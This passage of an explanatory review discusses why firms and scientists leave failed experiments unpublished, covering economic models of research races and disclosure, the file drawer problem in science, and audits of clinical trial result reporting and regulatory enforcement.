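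### Paying the partner who succeeds

Hu and Zou propose a contract that removes free-riding without anyone observing effort. If exactly one partner succeeds in a period, each of the others pays that partner a share of their own gain. If several succeed at once, nobody pays. The share rises the longer the project goes without success, but always leaves the others with part of the reward. With the right shares, every partner chooses the planner's level of effort.

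*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) likewise finds that redistributing the reward between the winner and the losers can restore efficiency when effort is hidden. Such contracts require the partners to agree on who made the breakthrough, which may be hard when one partner's result builds on another's. Too large a payment would also give each partner a reason to hide useful findings from the others. Hu and Zou's contract avoids this problem only because they assume the partners have no partial findings to share.

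## When a competitor chooses to reveal a failure

A well-known argument in economics suggests that dead ends like those of Akcigit and Liu's firms should be hard to keep secret. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of it in 1981. Economists call it unravelling because one informed party after another becomes unable to stay silent.

### How silence unravels

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $10, $20 or $30 to buyers. The seller knows the value and can prove it for free, and buyers know this. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $20. A seller with a $30 product would therefore show the proof. Buyers would then realise that a silent seller's product was worth $10 or $20 and would pay only $15, so a seller with a $20 product would show its proof too. That leaves only the $10 product, and its seller gains nothing by hiding the value.

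The argument requires buyers to assume the worst about a silent seller, and people in experiments do not fully do so. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected the other player to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Players who received no information were not suspicious enough. If buyers in the example paid $14 for a product whose seller said nothing, a seller with a $10 product would gain $4 by keeping quiet.

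Employers make a similar mistake. Lane and Zhou (2021) compared how employers responded to job applications that did or did not state the applicant's degree class. Employers treated applicants who left it out much like those who reported a middling class, and significantly better than those who reported the lowest.

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, studied senders competing for receivers who strongly preferred disclosed information. The senders disclosed more than they did without competition, and the receivers ended up better off. Receivers' beliefs about undisclosed information did not change significantly, so greater suspicion does not explain the improvement.

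In all three studies, the person with the information wanted the receiver to think well of it. The results so help explain why sellers can hide bad news from buyers, but nobody in these studies was a rival who might waste money on a dead end. If competing researchers were as trusting as the receivers, they would infer less from a rival's silence than Akcigit and Liu assume. They would be less likely to abandon good lines of research early, but would spend longer on lines the rival already knew to be worthless.

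### Failures that nobody knows about

Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the evidence exists, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that only half of the sellers have tested their products, and that the rest cannot prove they have not. A silent seller may then be hiding a bad result or have no result at all, so buyers who reason correctly will pay $17.50 for its product. Sellers with proof of a $20 or $30 product still show it, but a seller with proof of a $10 product hides it and gains $7.50.

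If 90% of sellers have run the test, a seller who stays silent still gets $12.50. Sellers can hide a bad result unless buyers are sure that every seller has run the test.

Failed experiments fit Dye's case well. A company that screens thousands of compounds in its own laboratory need not explain why it did not publish a result on one of them, since outsiders do not know it tested that compound. Even if they know a study began, they may not know whether it has finished.

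### Why a rival's suspicion does not force disclosure

Sellers are under pressure to disclose because buyers who suspect the worst pay less. But in Akcigit and Liu's race, a firm that finds a dead end never does better by reporting it, however suspicious its rival is. At worst, the rival guesses the truth, leaves the risky line and competes for the safe prize, and a report would make this certain.

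Claims of failure without evidence would not help either. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) note in *Information disclosure in preemption races* that firms would always make such claims to discourage rivals, so nobody would learn anything from them.

### What a firm could gain by revealing a failure

A firm might reveal real failures so that a rival abandons a line of research the firm still wants. In the running example, a lone player stops after five failures. Suppose a firm fails four times and then succeeds. If it publishes only the four failures, a rival that has failed once will count five failures and quit. The published data are genuine, but they do not rule out a later success, so a careful rival would give them less weight, especially if the firm was still working on the same line.

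Drug companies respond to news of this kind. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger, who found that a company was more likely to drop a project after a rival using similar technology left the race, even though the rival's exit made the race easier to win.

Revealing a failure could also discourage new entrants. A company that already sells the standard treatment benefits when outsiders conclude that a new approach does not work, so it has good reason to publish its own failed attempt. However, most formal work on deterrence concerns successes. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, finds that a leading innovator sometimes reveals what it has achieved so far, even though this helps its rival, because doing so shows that it is committed to the project and may persuade the rival to give up. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in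 a Patent Race*, finds that a firm has reason to reveal a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. Song and Zhao (2021), in *Dynamic R&D competition under uncertainty and strategic disclosure*, model a two-stage race in which firms earn a reward for declaring each success. Firms disclose a solution to the first stage if they find it early, withhold it if they find it later, and eventually quit if they do not find it.

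Larger prizes can lead firms to conceal even their successes. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to its rival, but the patent application reveals the discovery. The rival may then stop looking for the new technology and rush to finish with the old one, which strengthens its position in bargaining over the licence. Kim and Poggi show that firms hide the discovery when two conditions are both met: the prize is large, and the law strongly protects a firm that has found the same technology independently and used it in secret.

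Defense against rivals' patents is another possible motive. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000) observe in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* that research firms publish a surprising amount. The usual explanation is that once a finding is public, nobody else can patent it. This might lead a firm to publish partial results from a line of research it is abandoning, but a result showing only that a compound is toxic gives it nothing to defend. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki note in *Rewarding Failure* that intellectual property law rewards successful research and offers no comparable reward for failures.

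Finally, a firm might disclose its failures in exchange for its rival's. In Akcigit and Liu's drug example, the weaker firm gains about $4.5 million by hiding an early dead end, while secrecy costs the two firms together about $25 million per contest. If the firms expected to meet in many contests and would split the savings equally, each would lose far more if the exchange ended than it would gain by hiding one failure. But this would deter cheating only if each firm could detect it. Akcigit and Liu's firms cannot see which line of research their rival is pursuing, so a firm could hide a dead end by saying it had found nothing.

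*Strategic Disclosure in Research Races*, by Dong, Kalyan Chatterjee, Kaustav Das and Nicolas Klein, addresses the same subject. It was still under review at the *Journal of Economic Theory* in July 2026.

### When competition uses up the benefit

If firms will not publish their failures voluntarily, a government or funder could require them to. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2021) argue in *Negative results in science* that such a rule may achieve nothing and can do harm when competition is severe.

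In their model, several firms consider the same project, and each decides when to make an irreversible investment in it. Only the first to invest can earn anything, and only if the project is good. While they wait, each firm may privately discover that the project is bad. Such discoveries occur at a steady average rate if the project is bad and never if it is good. Waiting without bad news therefore makes a firm more optimistic, unlike in the benchmark, where a firm waits for a success. A firm that discovers a failure drops out, and the other firms learn of the failure with probability x, which is 1 if failures are always public and 0 if they are always hidden.

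Suppose that the investment costs $60 million and a good project earns $100 million, so a firm breaks even by investing when it is 60% sure that the project is good. The project has a 50% chance of being good, one firm takes two and a half years on average to expose a bad project, and the discount rate is 10% a year. The formulas of Bobtcheff and colleagues give the following results.

| Arrangement | When investment occurs | Bad projects that receive investment | Expected combined profit |
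|---|---|---|---|
| Two competitors, failures public | After 6 months | 67% | $0 |
| Two competitors, failures hidden | After 12 months at the earliest | 67% | $0 |
| One firm with no competitor | After 5 years | 13% | $9.7 million |
| Two firms acting as one, failures shared | After 3 years and 3 months | 7% | $12.8 million |

A firm with no competitor would wait to invest until it was much more than 60% sure. If it had a competitor, waiting that long would let the competitor win by investing slightly sooner. Competition therefore brings investment forward to the point where its expected profit is zero.

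When failures are hidden, a firm that is first to invest has to consider that its rival may have found a failure and dropped out. This winner's curse makes each firm wait longer for its own evidence. When failures are public, the firms learn faster but also invest sooner. These two effects cancel exactly, so the chance that a bad project receives investment is the same whether failures are public or hidden.

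### Why a cautious planner might prefer secrecy

Firms in the model ignore harm to people other than the experimenters. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that if a planner considers failed investments worse than the firms do, the planner prefers failures to stay hidden, because investment then happens later. They present this as a possible argument against mandatory disclosure.

The argument is weaker than it first appears. Suppose that each failed investment in the example also does $10 million of damage to other people. A competing firm invests when it is 60% sure of success, so each investment does an expected $4 million of damage to others. Secrecy postpones bad investments without reducing their number, so its only advantage is that later losses are discounted. If a planner could require firms to gather more evidence before investing, fewer bad projects would go ahead, and publishing failures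 would then help.

The model also leaves out the most important cost in Akcigit and Liu's. Its firms learn without spending anything while they wait and have no other line of research to move to, so a published failure cannot save a rival research spending or free its staff for better work. Bobtcheff and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to the kind of news that firms receive. Their result shows that faster learning need not help competitors who can respond by acting sooner, but we can learn little from it about the cost of repeated experiments.

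### Paying only some firms to publish

The two effects no longer cancel if one firm discloses more than the other. Suppose that, with no discounting, one firm in the example publishes every failure and the other publishes none. The secretive firm sees both firms' failures, while its rival sees only its own and will not risk investing for the first 12 months, which gives the secretive firm time to learn. The secretive firm can expect to earn $6.7 million from the race, and its rival earns nothing.

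Bobtcheff and colleagues find that the firms' combined profit is highest when their disclosure rates are as far apart as possible. They then let each firm commit to a disclosure rate before the race, with a reward for every failure it publishes. A firm gains most by hiding its failures if its rival publishes everything, but if the rival publishes nothing, hiding them brings no advantage and the firm does better to publish and collect the reward. This is a reason to doubt that competitors will start to exchange failures without an enforceable agreement, at least if they compete only once.

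The best reward in the example is also $6.7 million. With that reward, each firm is equally likely to publish everything or nothing, so the firms have an even chance of choosing different policies. Their expected combined profit, excluding rewards, is $3.3 million. A reward of $13.3 million would persuade both to publish everything, but their profit from the race would fall back to zero.

These conclusions change when the loser of the race also earns something. A rule that raises both firms' disclosure rates by the same amount lowers their combined profit if the loser gets very little, but raises it if the loser gets enough. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend making competition less severe before requiring disclosure. They cite an estimate by Hill and Stein that scientists in molecular biology whose work is "scooped" receive only 20% fewer citations. In a field like that, the model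 gives little reason to oppose publishing failures.

### Contests that hide successes

A sponsor who offers a prize can also decide what contestants learn about each other. Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu studied this choice in *Contests for Experimentation* (2017). In their model, contestants work on a project that may be impossible, and the sponsor wants at least one success but cannot see their effort. If successes are public, the best rule is to give the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed. The sponsor can sometimes do better by hiding all successes until a deadline and then dividing the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded.

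Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 40, and a month of work costs 1. The project is good with probability 0.5, and a good project takes an average of ten months of full-time work to succeed.

| Rules of the contest | Longest time each contestant works | Chance of missing a good project |
|---|---|---|
| Successes public, first takes all | 5.5 months | 33% |
| Successes hidden, first takes all | 4.5 months | 41% |
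| Successes hidden, prize shared equally | 6.9 months | 25% |

When successes are public, a contestant who has heard nothing knows that both have failed so far, and soon becomes pessimistic. Hiding successes removes this discouragement, as silence does in the delayed plan of Heidhues and colleagues. But if the first contestant to succeed takes the whole prize, each also has to worry that the other has already won, and stops even earlier than when successes are public. Sharing the prize solves this problem because a contestant who succeeds late still earns half.

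Some of the extra effort is wasted because, if the project is good, both contestants succeed a quarter of the time, and the second success is worth nothing to the sponsor. The arrangement also works only while contestants don't know about each other's failures. If each had to report regularly that it had not yet succeeded, the other would become pessimistic as quickly as in the public contest.

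## Unpublished negative results in science

Firms in a patent race hide failed experiments because they gain when a rival wastes work repeating them. Scientists also leave many failed studies unpublished, usually with no rival in mind, but a colleague who unknowingly repeats one still wastes time and money.

The first sign of the problem was how rarely journals published failures. Theodore Sterling checked a year's issues of four leading psychology journals and reported in 1959 that only 2.7% of the articles using significance tests had failed to find a significant result. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to have been right 97% of the time, so many null (nonsignificant) results probably went unpublished.

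Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, named the problem of unpublished null results after the file drawers where researchers leave them. In the extreme case he described, journals publish only the 5% of studies that came out significant by chance, and the other 95% stay in the laboratory.

### How many hidden studies would overturn a finding

Rosenthal could not count the studies in the file drawer, so he calculated how many there would have to be to overturn a published finding. Each study has a z-score, the distance of its result from zero in standard errors. When the hypothesis predicts the direction of the effect, a z-score above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. To combine K studies, Rosenthal added up their z-scores and divided the sum by √K. If X hidden studies have z-scores that average zero, including them leaves the sum unchanged but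 raises the divisor to √(K+X). With Z for the mean z-score of the published studies, the combined result falls to 1.645 when

X = (K/2.706)(K·Z² − 2.706)

where 2.706 is the square of 1.645.

Suppose that ten published studies have a mean z-score of 1.2. A typical one is not significant on its own, but their combined z-score is 12/√10, or 3.8, far above the threshold. The formula gives an X of 43 hidden studies. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as safe if X is more than 5K + 10, which is 60 for ten studies, so this finding does not pass.

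The weak point is the assumption that hidden studies average zero. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, describe a correction that Iyengar and Greenhouse proposed in 1988. If there is no real effect and only significant results are published, the hidden studies are the lower 95%, and their average is about −0.11. Each one then lowers the sum as well as raising the divisor, so about 23 are enough to overturn the finding. But if the effect is real and most studies are too small to detect it, the hidden ones will average more than zero. At an average of 0.5, no number of them would overturn the finding in the example.

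Reviewers in psychology and ecology used Rosenthal's number more than any other check for publication bias except a visual one, according to surveys cited by Fragkos and colleagues. The number is an estimate of how many hidden studies it would take to overturn a finding, not how many exist. To count the hidden studies that exist, researchers need a list of studies drawn up before the results were known.

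### Following studies from funding to publication

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS). TESS, funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of American adults. Its reviewers accept fewer than a quarter of proposals, and it requires samples large enough to detect the effects that researchers expect, so the unpublished studies are unlikely to be simply the bad ones.

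Franco and colleagues traced 221 studies from 2002 to 2012, partly by emailing the researchers. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses and null if the data supported few or none.

| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published | Share published among those written up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) | 59% |
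| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) | 56% |
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) | 64% |

Researchers published strong results about three times as often as null ones, but nearly all of the difference arose before any editor was involved. Once they had written up a null result, they published it almost as often as a strong one. That comparison covers only 17 null studies, and researchers may have chosen to write up their most interesting null results, so it is weak evidence that editors treat null results fairly. But Franco and colleagues also cite studies of medical journals and conferences, which consistently found little or no bias among editors.

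The researchers in this sample had won a competitive grant and collected expensive data, which gave them more reason than most to publish whatever they found. Franco and colleagues therefore think the problem is unlikely to be milder in the rest of social science.

The problem may have become milder since. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) examined later projects from the same programme and found that researchers still failed to write up null results, but that this tendency was substantially smaller than in the previous decade. The later period coincides with the open science movement, which encourages researchers to register their plans and share their data. Changing attitudes may explain the decline, but a comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes.

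Registering a study does not ensure that its result appears. Ensinck and Lakens, in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, sampled 169 studies registered by November 2017 on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research plans and data. After at least four years, researchers had publicly shared 104 of them, or 62%. The website makes every registration public after four years at most, so outsiders can learn that someone planned the study. This partly solves the problem Dye identified, that people cannot be suspicious about evidence they do not know exists.

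### Deciding to publish before the results are known

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Neither the author nor the editor can then drop the paper because its results were negative. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. It found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

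The file drawer probably explains only part of this gap. Suppose ordinary studies, published or not, succeed 44% of the time, as the registered reports did. For selection alone to raise the share in print to 96%, null results would have to reach print at about 3% of the rate of positive ones. In the TESS data, null results reached print at 34% of the rate of strong ones, which would raise the share to only about 70%. The two sets of studies are not closely comparable, so this calculation is rough.

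Some of the remaining gap may come from researchers who try several analyses and report the one that works, a practice that registered reports make difficult. Scheel and colleagues mention the resulting false positives as a plausible factor alongside publication bias. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, in which case the gap would overstate both problems.

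### Who conceals, and why

Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed emails from researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen believed the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given it a lower priority and turned to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

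The researchers who answered Ensinck and Lakens most often gave practical reasons for not publishing, such as a lack of time or a change of job. Null results were the next most common reason, followed by rejection in peer review. Nobody reported wanting to keep a rival working on a dead end, though a researcher with that motive might not admit it in an email.

These scientists stay silent mostly because writing up a result takes work, as in Marlats and Ménager's model, and not because they gain from secrecy, as the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model do. A funder's reward might therefore only need to compensate them for a few weeks spent on a paper that journals seem unlikely to accept. Franco and colleagues suggest prestigious outlets for null results and penalties for grant holders who do not write up their studies.

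Authors make most of the decisions to leave null results unpublished, but editors may be partly responsible. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues point out in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) that authors who do not submit null results may be responding sensibly to what editors prefer. Franco and colleagues' data cannot exclude this, because they cannot show whether an editor would have rejected a result that was never submitted.

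### How repetition turns silence into error

In the benchmark model, a bad option never succeeds, so every success is genuine and hidden failures waste only time and money. Statistical tests, however, sometimes produce a success by chance. Suppose that 14 laboratories independently test the same false hypothesis at the 5% level. Each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all 14 do so is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. There is therefore a 51% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If the others don't publish their null results, other researchers will see only the positive results.

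The harm this does depends on how much readers conclude from a single paper. If a reader initially gives the hypothesis a 50% chance and knows that such studies detect a true effect 80% of the time, one positive result raises that estimate to 94%. Also seeing 13 null results would lower it to less than one in ten million.

If the laboratories worked one after another and published everything, most would never need to run the test. Two null results at the start would lower the belief to 4%, and if everyone then gave up, the chance of a false positive would be 10% instead of 51%.

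Nissen and colleagues model this process over a longer series of tests. Readers in the model update their beliefs correctly on each published result but do not allow for missing results. Researchers accept a claim as fact when belief in it rises high enough and drop it when belief falls low enough. Whether belief in a false claim tends to rise or fall depends on how often negative results are published compared with positive ones.

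With 5% false positives and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the formulas of Nissen and colleagues imply that belief in a false claim rises on average only if negative results are published at less than about 9% of the rate of positive ones. The figure in the TESS data is 34%, well above that threshold. But Nissen and colleagues also illustrate the model with 20% false positives and a 60% chance of detecting a true effect, as might happen if researchers tried several analyses and had small samples. The threshold is then about 40%, and the TESS figure would fall below it. Leaving the same share of negative results unpublished is therefore much more dangerous in a field with careless methods.

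Readers in the model infer too little from silence, as the receivers did in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment. Nissen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that researchers can seldom estimate how much is missing.

### The case for publishing less

De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, argue that leaving some results unpublished can make the literature more informative. In their simulation, many teams, each with 50 subjects, measure the same effect, whose true size is 0.3 standard deviations. They compare publishing every result with publishing only those that differ significantly from the average of everything published so far.

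The second policy favours surprising results over positive ones. The first paper usually exaggerates the effect. Later teams then find it easier to publish results that are too low, and the average soon settles near the true size. After 40 publications, the average was typically off by 0.017, compared with 0.022 when every result was published. Without selection, it took 68 publications to get that close. De Winter and Happee think this matters because reviewers and editors can handle only so many papers on one question.

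Selective publication loses its advantage if researchers compare their results with zero, as most do, instead of with the current average. In that version of the simulation, the average stayed about 0.1 too high no matter how many papers appeared. De Winter and Happee concede that many fields probably do not correct themselves well enough for selective publication to work, and they do not recommend it.

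Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing of Statistically Significant Results*, object that the comparison counts papers but not the studies run to produce them. The simulated teams had to run about 704 studies to obtain 40 surprising results. If all 704 had been published, the typical error would have been 0.005.

They also point out that a reader sees only one literature and cannot know how close its average is to the truth. Selected results are widely scattered, so the effect seems to vary from study to study. A standard analysis that allows for such variation gives a margin of uncertainty more than twice as large as when every result is published. Researchers might then spend years looking for the cause of differences that selection had created.

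The second simulation is closer to the question of dead ends, because the true effect is zero. The teams stop when the published evidence rules out an effect of 0.2 or more. When every study is published, they stop after about four studies on average. When publication is selective, they stop after about eight published papers, but it takes 114 studies to produce those papers.

De Winter and Happee's argument therefore holds only if publishing a paper takes a lot of resources compared with running a study, and if authors choose which results to publish by how surprising they are. A field could reduce the burden on reviewers more efficiently by listing null results in a public database instead of publishing a full article for each. Where each study costs millions or puts people at risk, as in clinical trials, saving a few journal pages is a poor reason to repeat a study.

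### How often others repeat a hidden failure

Van Assen and colleagues assumed in their simulation that teams learn only from published work, which is why the 110 extra studies are wasted. There is little direct evidence of how often real researchers waste studies this way. Franco and colleagues suggest that researchers might be wasting effort on treatments that others have already found ineffective, but they followed each study only to its own publication and did not look for other teams that later tested the same idea.

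To measure the waste from duplicated studies, someone would have to match unpublished null results with later studies and find out whether the later team knew about the earlier result. Registrations on the Open Science Framework could help with the matching, although they give a study's plan and not necessarily its result. Researchers also hear about failures from colleagues and at conferences, so the number of unpublished studies may overstate how much is hidden.

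Some repetition would be worthwhile even if everyone published everything. In the example of the 14 laboratories, one null result lowers the belief only from 50% to 17%, because a study misses a true effect one time in five. A second laboratory that knew about the first failure might still reasonably run the test.

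## How many clinical trials go unreported

In most fields, no law makes researchers publish a failed study. Clinical trials are the main exception. A trial's sponsor, the company, university or agency legally responsible for it, must often list the trial in a public registry and later post the results there, whatever they are.

Rivals can learn something from a trial's registration even without its results. A company that sees a competitor's trial listed as finished is in much the same position as the players in Renault and colleagues' paper, who see each other's choices but not the results.

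### What the rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the national registry, within a year of the last participant's final visit for measuring the main outcome. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the act covered. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) explains that a final rule published in 2016 settled the question and that the first trials came due under it in January 2018. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. In February 2020, a federal court extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

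The duty to report results applies whether or not a product wins approval, so a company cannot escape it by abandoning a drug (National Law Review, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). But the law exempts feasibility studies of medical devices and Phase 1 trials, which test the safety and dose of a new drug in a small number of people, often healthy volunteers. A sponsor whose product is not yet on the market can also obtain a time-limited certificate of delay. In DeVito and colleagues' audit, about one in seven of the trials that would otherwise have been due had such a certificate.

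These exceptions cover much of the period when learning of a failure could still save a rival money. If the toxic compound described at the start had failed in animals or in a Phase 1 trial, US law would not have required its developer to report the result.

In the European Union, the Clinical Trials Regulation has applied since 2022. Sponsors must post a summary of results and a version for laypeople on a registry called CTIS within 12 months of the end of the trial, according to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network to letter* (2026). National regulators enforce the rule, and those in seven large member states can impose fines of up to €250,000, according to Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022). An older EU register had the same deadline, but Phase 1 trials in healthy adults were exempt from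 public posting.

Ethics codes go further than either law. In 2015 the World Health Organization called for the methods and results of every trial to be made available, as Goldacre (2015) describes in *How to Get All Trials Reported*. Since 2005, leading medical journals have also required researchers who want to publish a trial to register it before enrolling anyone. Yet *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

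### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of every trial it registered in support of the application, analyzed as it planned beforehand. The FDA's files therefore include trials that never reached a journal. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the files on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with the published literature.

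| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals reported 51 of the 74 trials, and 94% of those appeared positive. The FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

The drugs beat placebo by an average of 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, but by 0.31 in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues give the FDA's figure for the published trials alone as 0.37. Missing trials therefore account for a little over half of the exaggeration, and the way journal articles presented the published trials accounts for the rest. Eleven articles highlighted a favourable result as if it were the trial's main outcome, and nine of these left out the disappointing main result. Turner and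 others found a milder form of the same bias in a 2022 update on newer antidepressants.

The study provides little evidence about dead ends, because the FDA eventually approved all 12 drugs. The results also weren't completely secret. Turner's team got the reviews of the older drugs from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and a determined competitor could have requested them too. Doctors and patients, who relied on journals, were more likely to be misled.

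### What audits of the registries found

Researchers audit a registry by counting how many of the trials past their reporting deadline have results. DeVito and colleagues did this for every trial they could identify as due to report under the US final rule by September 2019. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (2018) covers the older European register. Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, led the first audit of the newer one, CTIS, and describes it in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (2026). The FDA announced its own count in April 2026.

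| Registry and year of the count | Trials due | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older EU register, 2018 | 7,274 | Not stated | 49.5% |
| ClinicalTrials.gov, 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| CTIS, 2026 | 234 | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| ClinicalTrials.gov, FDA's count, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 70.4% |

The two American counts suggest that the share of trials with no results fell from 36% to 30% in less than seven years. This is weak evidence of improvement. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say which period it examined or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than devices.

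### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. It asked them to comply voluntarily before it considered further action. Formal action has been rare. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counted 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and only eight notices of noncompliance since 2021. One of the eight gave Acceleron 30 days to report a trial of a cancer drug the company had scrapped. The trial had begun in 2012, so anyone working on a similar drug could have waited nine years for the result. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent two more notices in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex.

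The FDA has also begun to reveal failures itself. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of the letters it sends companies to explain why it will not approve a product. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* said companies can no longer easily misrepresent why a product was rejected.

In Europe, the CTIS audit found that 98 of the 234 due trials lacked substantive results. Some sponsors had met the deadline with incomplete documents. The team found 47 documents submitted as results that lacked data on a main outcome, the number of participants, or both. In July the EMA announced email reminders, better monitoring and regular publication of reporting rates. According to Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, by November the agency put the share of due trials missing results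 at under 10%.

That would be a large fall from 42% in about half a year, and some of it may come from how results were counted. Regulators do not appear to check what the documents contain, whereas the audit rejected 47 as inadequate. Accepting all 47 would still have left at least 22% of trials without results. Reminders, newly due trials and deadline extensions could explain the rest of the difference.

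### Companies report more than universities

Audits find that companies report trial results more often than universities do. We would expect the opposite if companies were hiding dead ends from their competitors, since universities have no drug to sell. In DeVito and colleagues' data, the odds that a company reported on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government, after adjusting for differences between their trials. If universities reported 30% of some type of trial on time, this would imply a rate of 57% for companies. Government-sponsored trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Endpoints News' *Pharma companies outperform institutions in European clinical trial reporting* describes a similar pattern on the older EU register, where companies did better than universities, hospitals and charities.

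However, once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it. Companies may routinely post most results and deliberately withhold a few, while universities may simply be slow to post many of theirs. But some overdue company trials may belong to firms that closed or lost the staff who ran them, and the registry does not distinguish these from trials whose results were deliberately withheld.

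The comparison is also a poor test of strategic concealment, because companies have more to lose from a dispute with the FDA and the law already lets them withhold Phase 1 results and delay others while a product is in development. A better test, which none of these audits ran, would compare companies that have a close rival on the same type of drug with companies that do not.

### Neglect and intent

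Much of the non-reporting looks like neglect. After adjustment, the odds of reporting were 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Large sponsors are more likely to have staff and software to manage reporting. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of American academic centres, found that 82% of those with more than 1,000 registry records used an electronic system to manage them, compared with 28% of those with fewer than 100. National Law Review lists ordinary causes among companies too, such as losing track of closing dates and poor coordination with contractors.

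Sponsors also respond to reminders. In January 2019 a committee of the British Parliament told universities to report their overdue drug trials by that summer. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) examined this intervention. By May 2021, leading British public sponsors had posted results for 94% of their due trials on the older EU register, compared with 55% for such sponsors across Europe. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' trials on that register, almost none of which were covered by the law, lacked results in October 2020. The two registers hold different kinds of trials, but a gap this wide suggests that outside pressure mattered a great deal. A sponsor with something to hide might also give way under pressure, so the response to reminders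 does not prove that every earlier failure to report was innocent.

Neglect does not easily explain which antidepressant trials went unpublished. Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 went unpublished, compared with only one of the 38 positive trials. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors or journals were responsible, but someone had to choose which outcome to highlight in the 11 misleading articles. There have also been allegations of deliberate suppression. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit over results on its antidepressant paroxetine in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*).

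The concealment in these cases was probably aimed at doctors and patients. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, also pointed to investors in April 2026, when he said that sponsors must publish results whatever the effect on their share price. He accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but the FDA's announcement did not compare the outcomes of the missing trials with those of the reported ones. A company that misleads doctors or investors may also keep its rivals uninformed, but it would have the same motive if it had no rivals.

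### What an audit cannot tell

A result missing from a registry may be available elsewhere. In the California study, 46% of trials had results in the registry, but 81% had results in a registry, journal or conference abstract within five years. Audits of a single registry can therefore overstate how much is hidden. They can also understate it, because they leave out exempt trials and trials that nobody registered.

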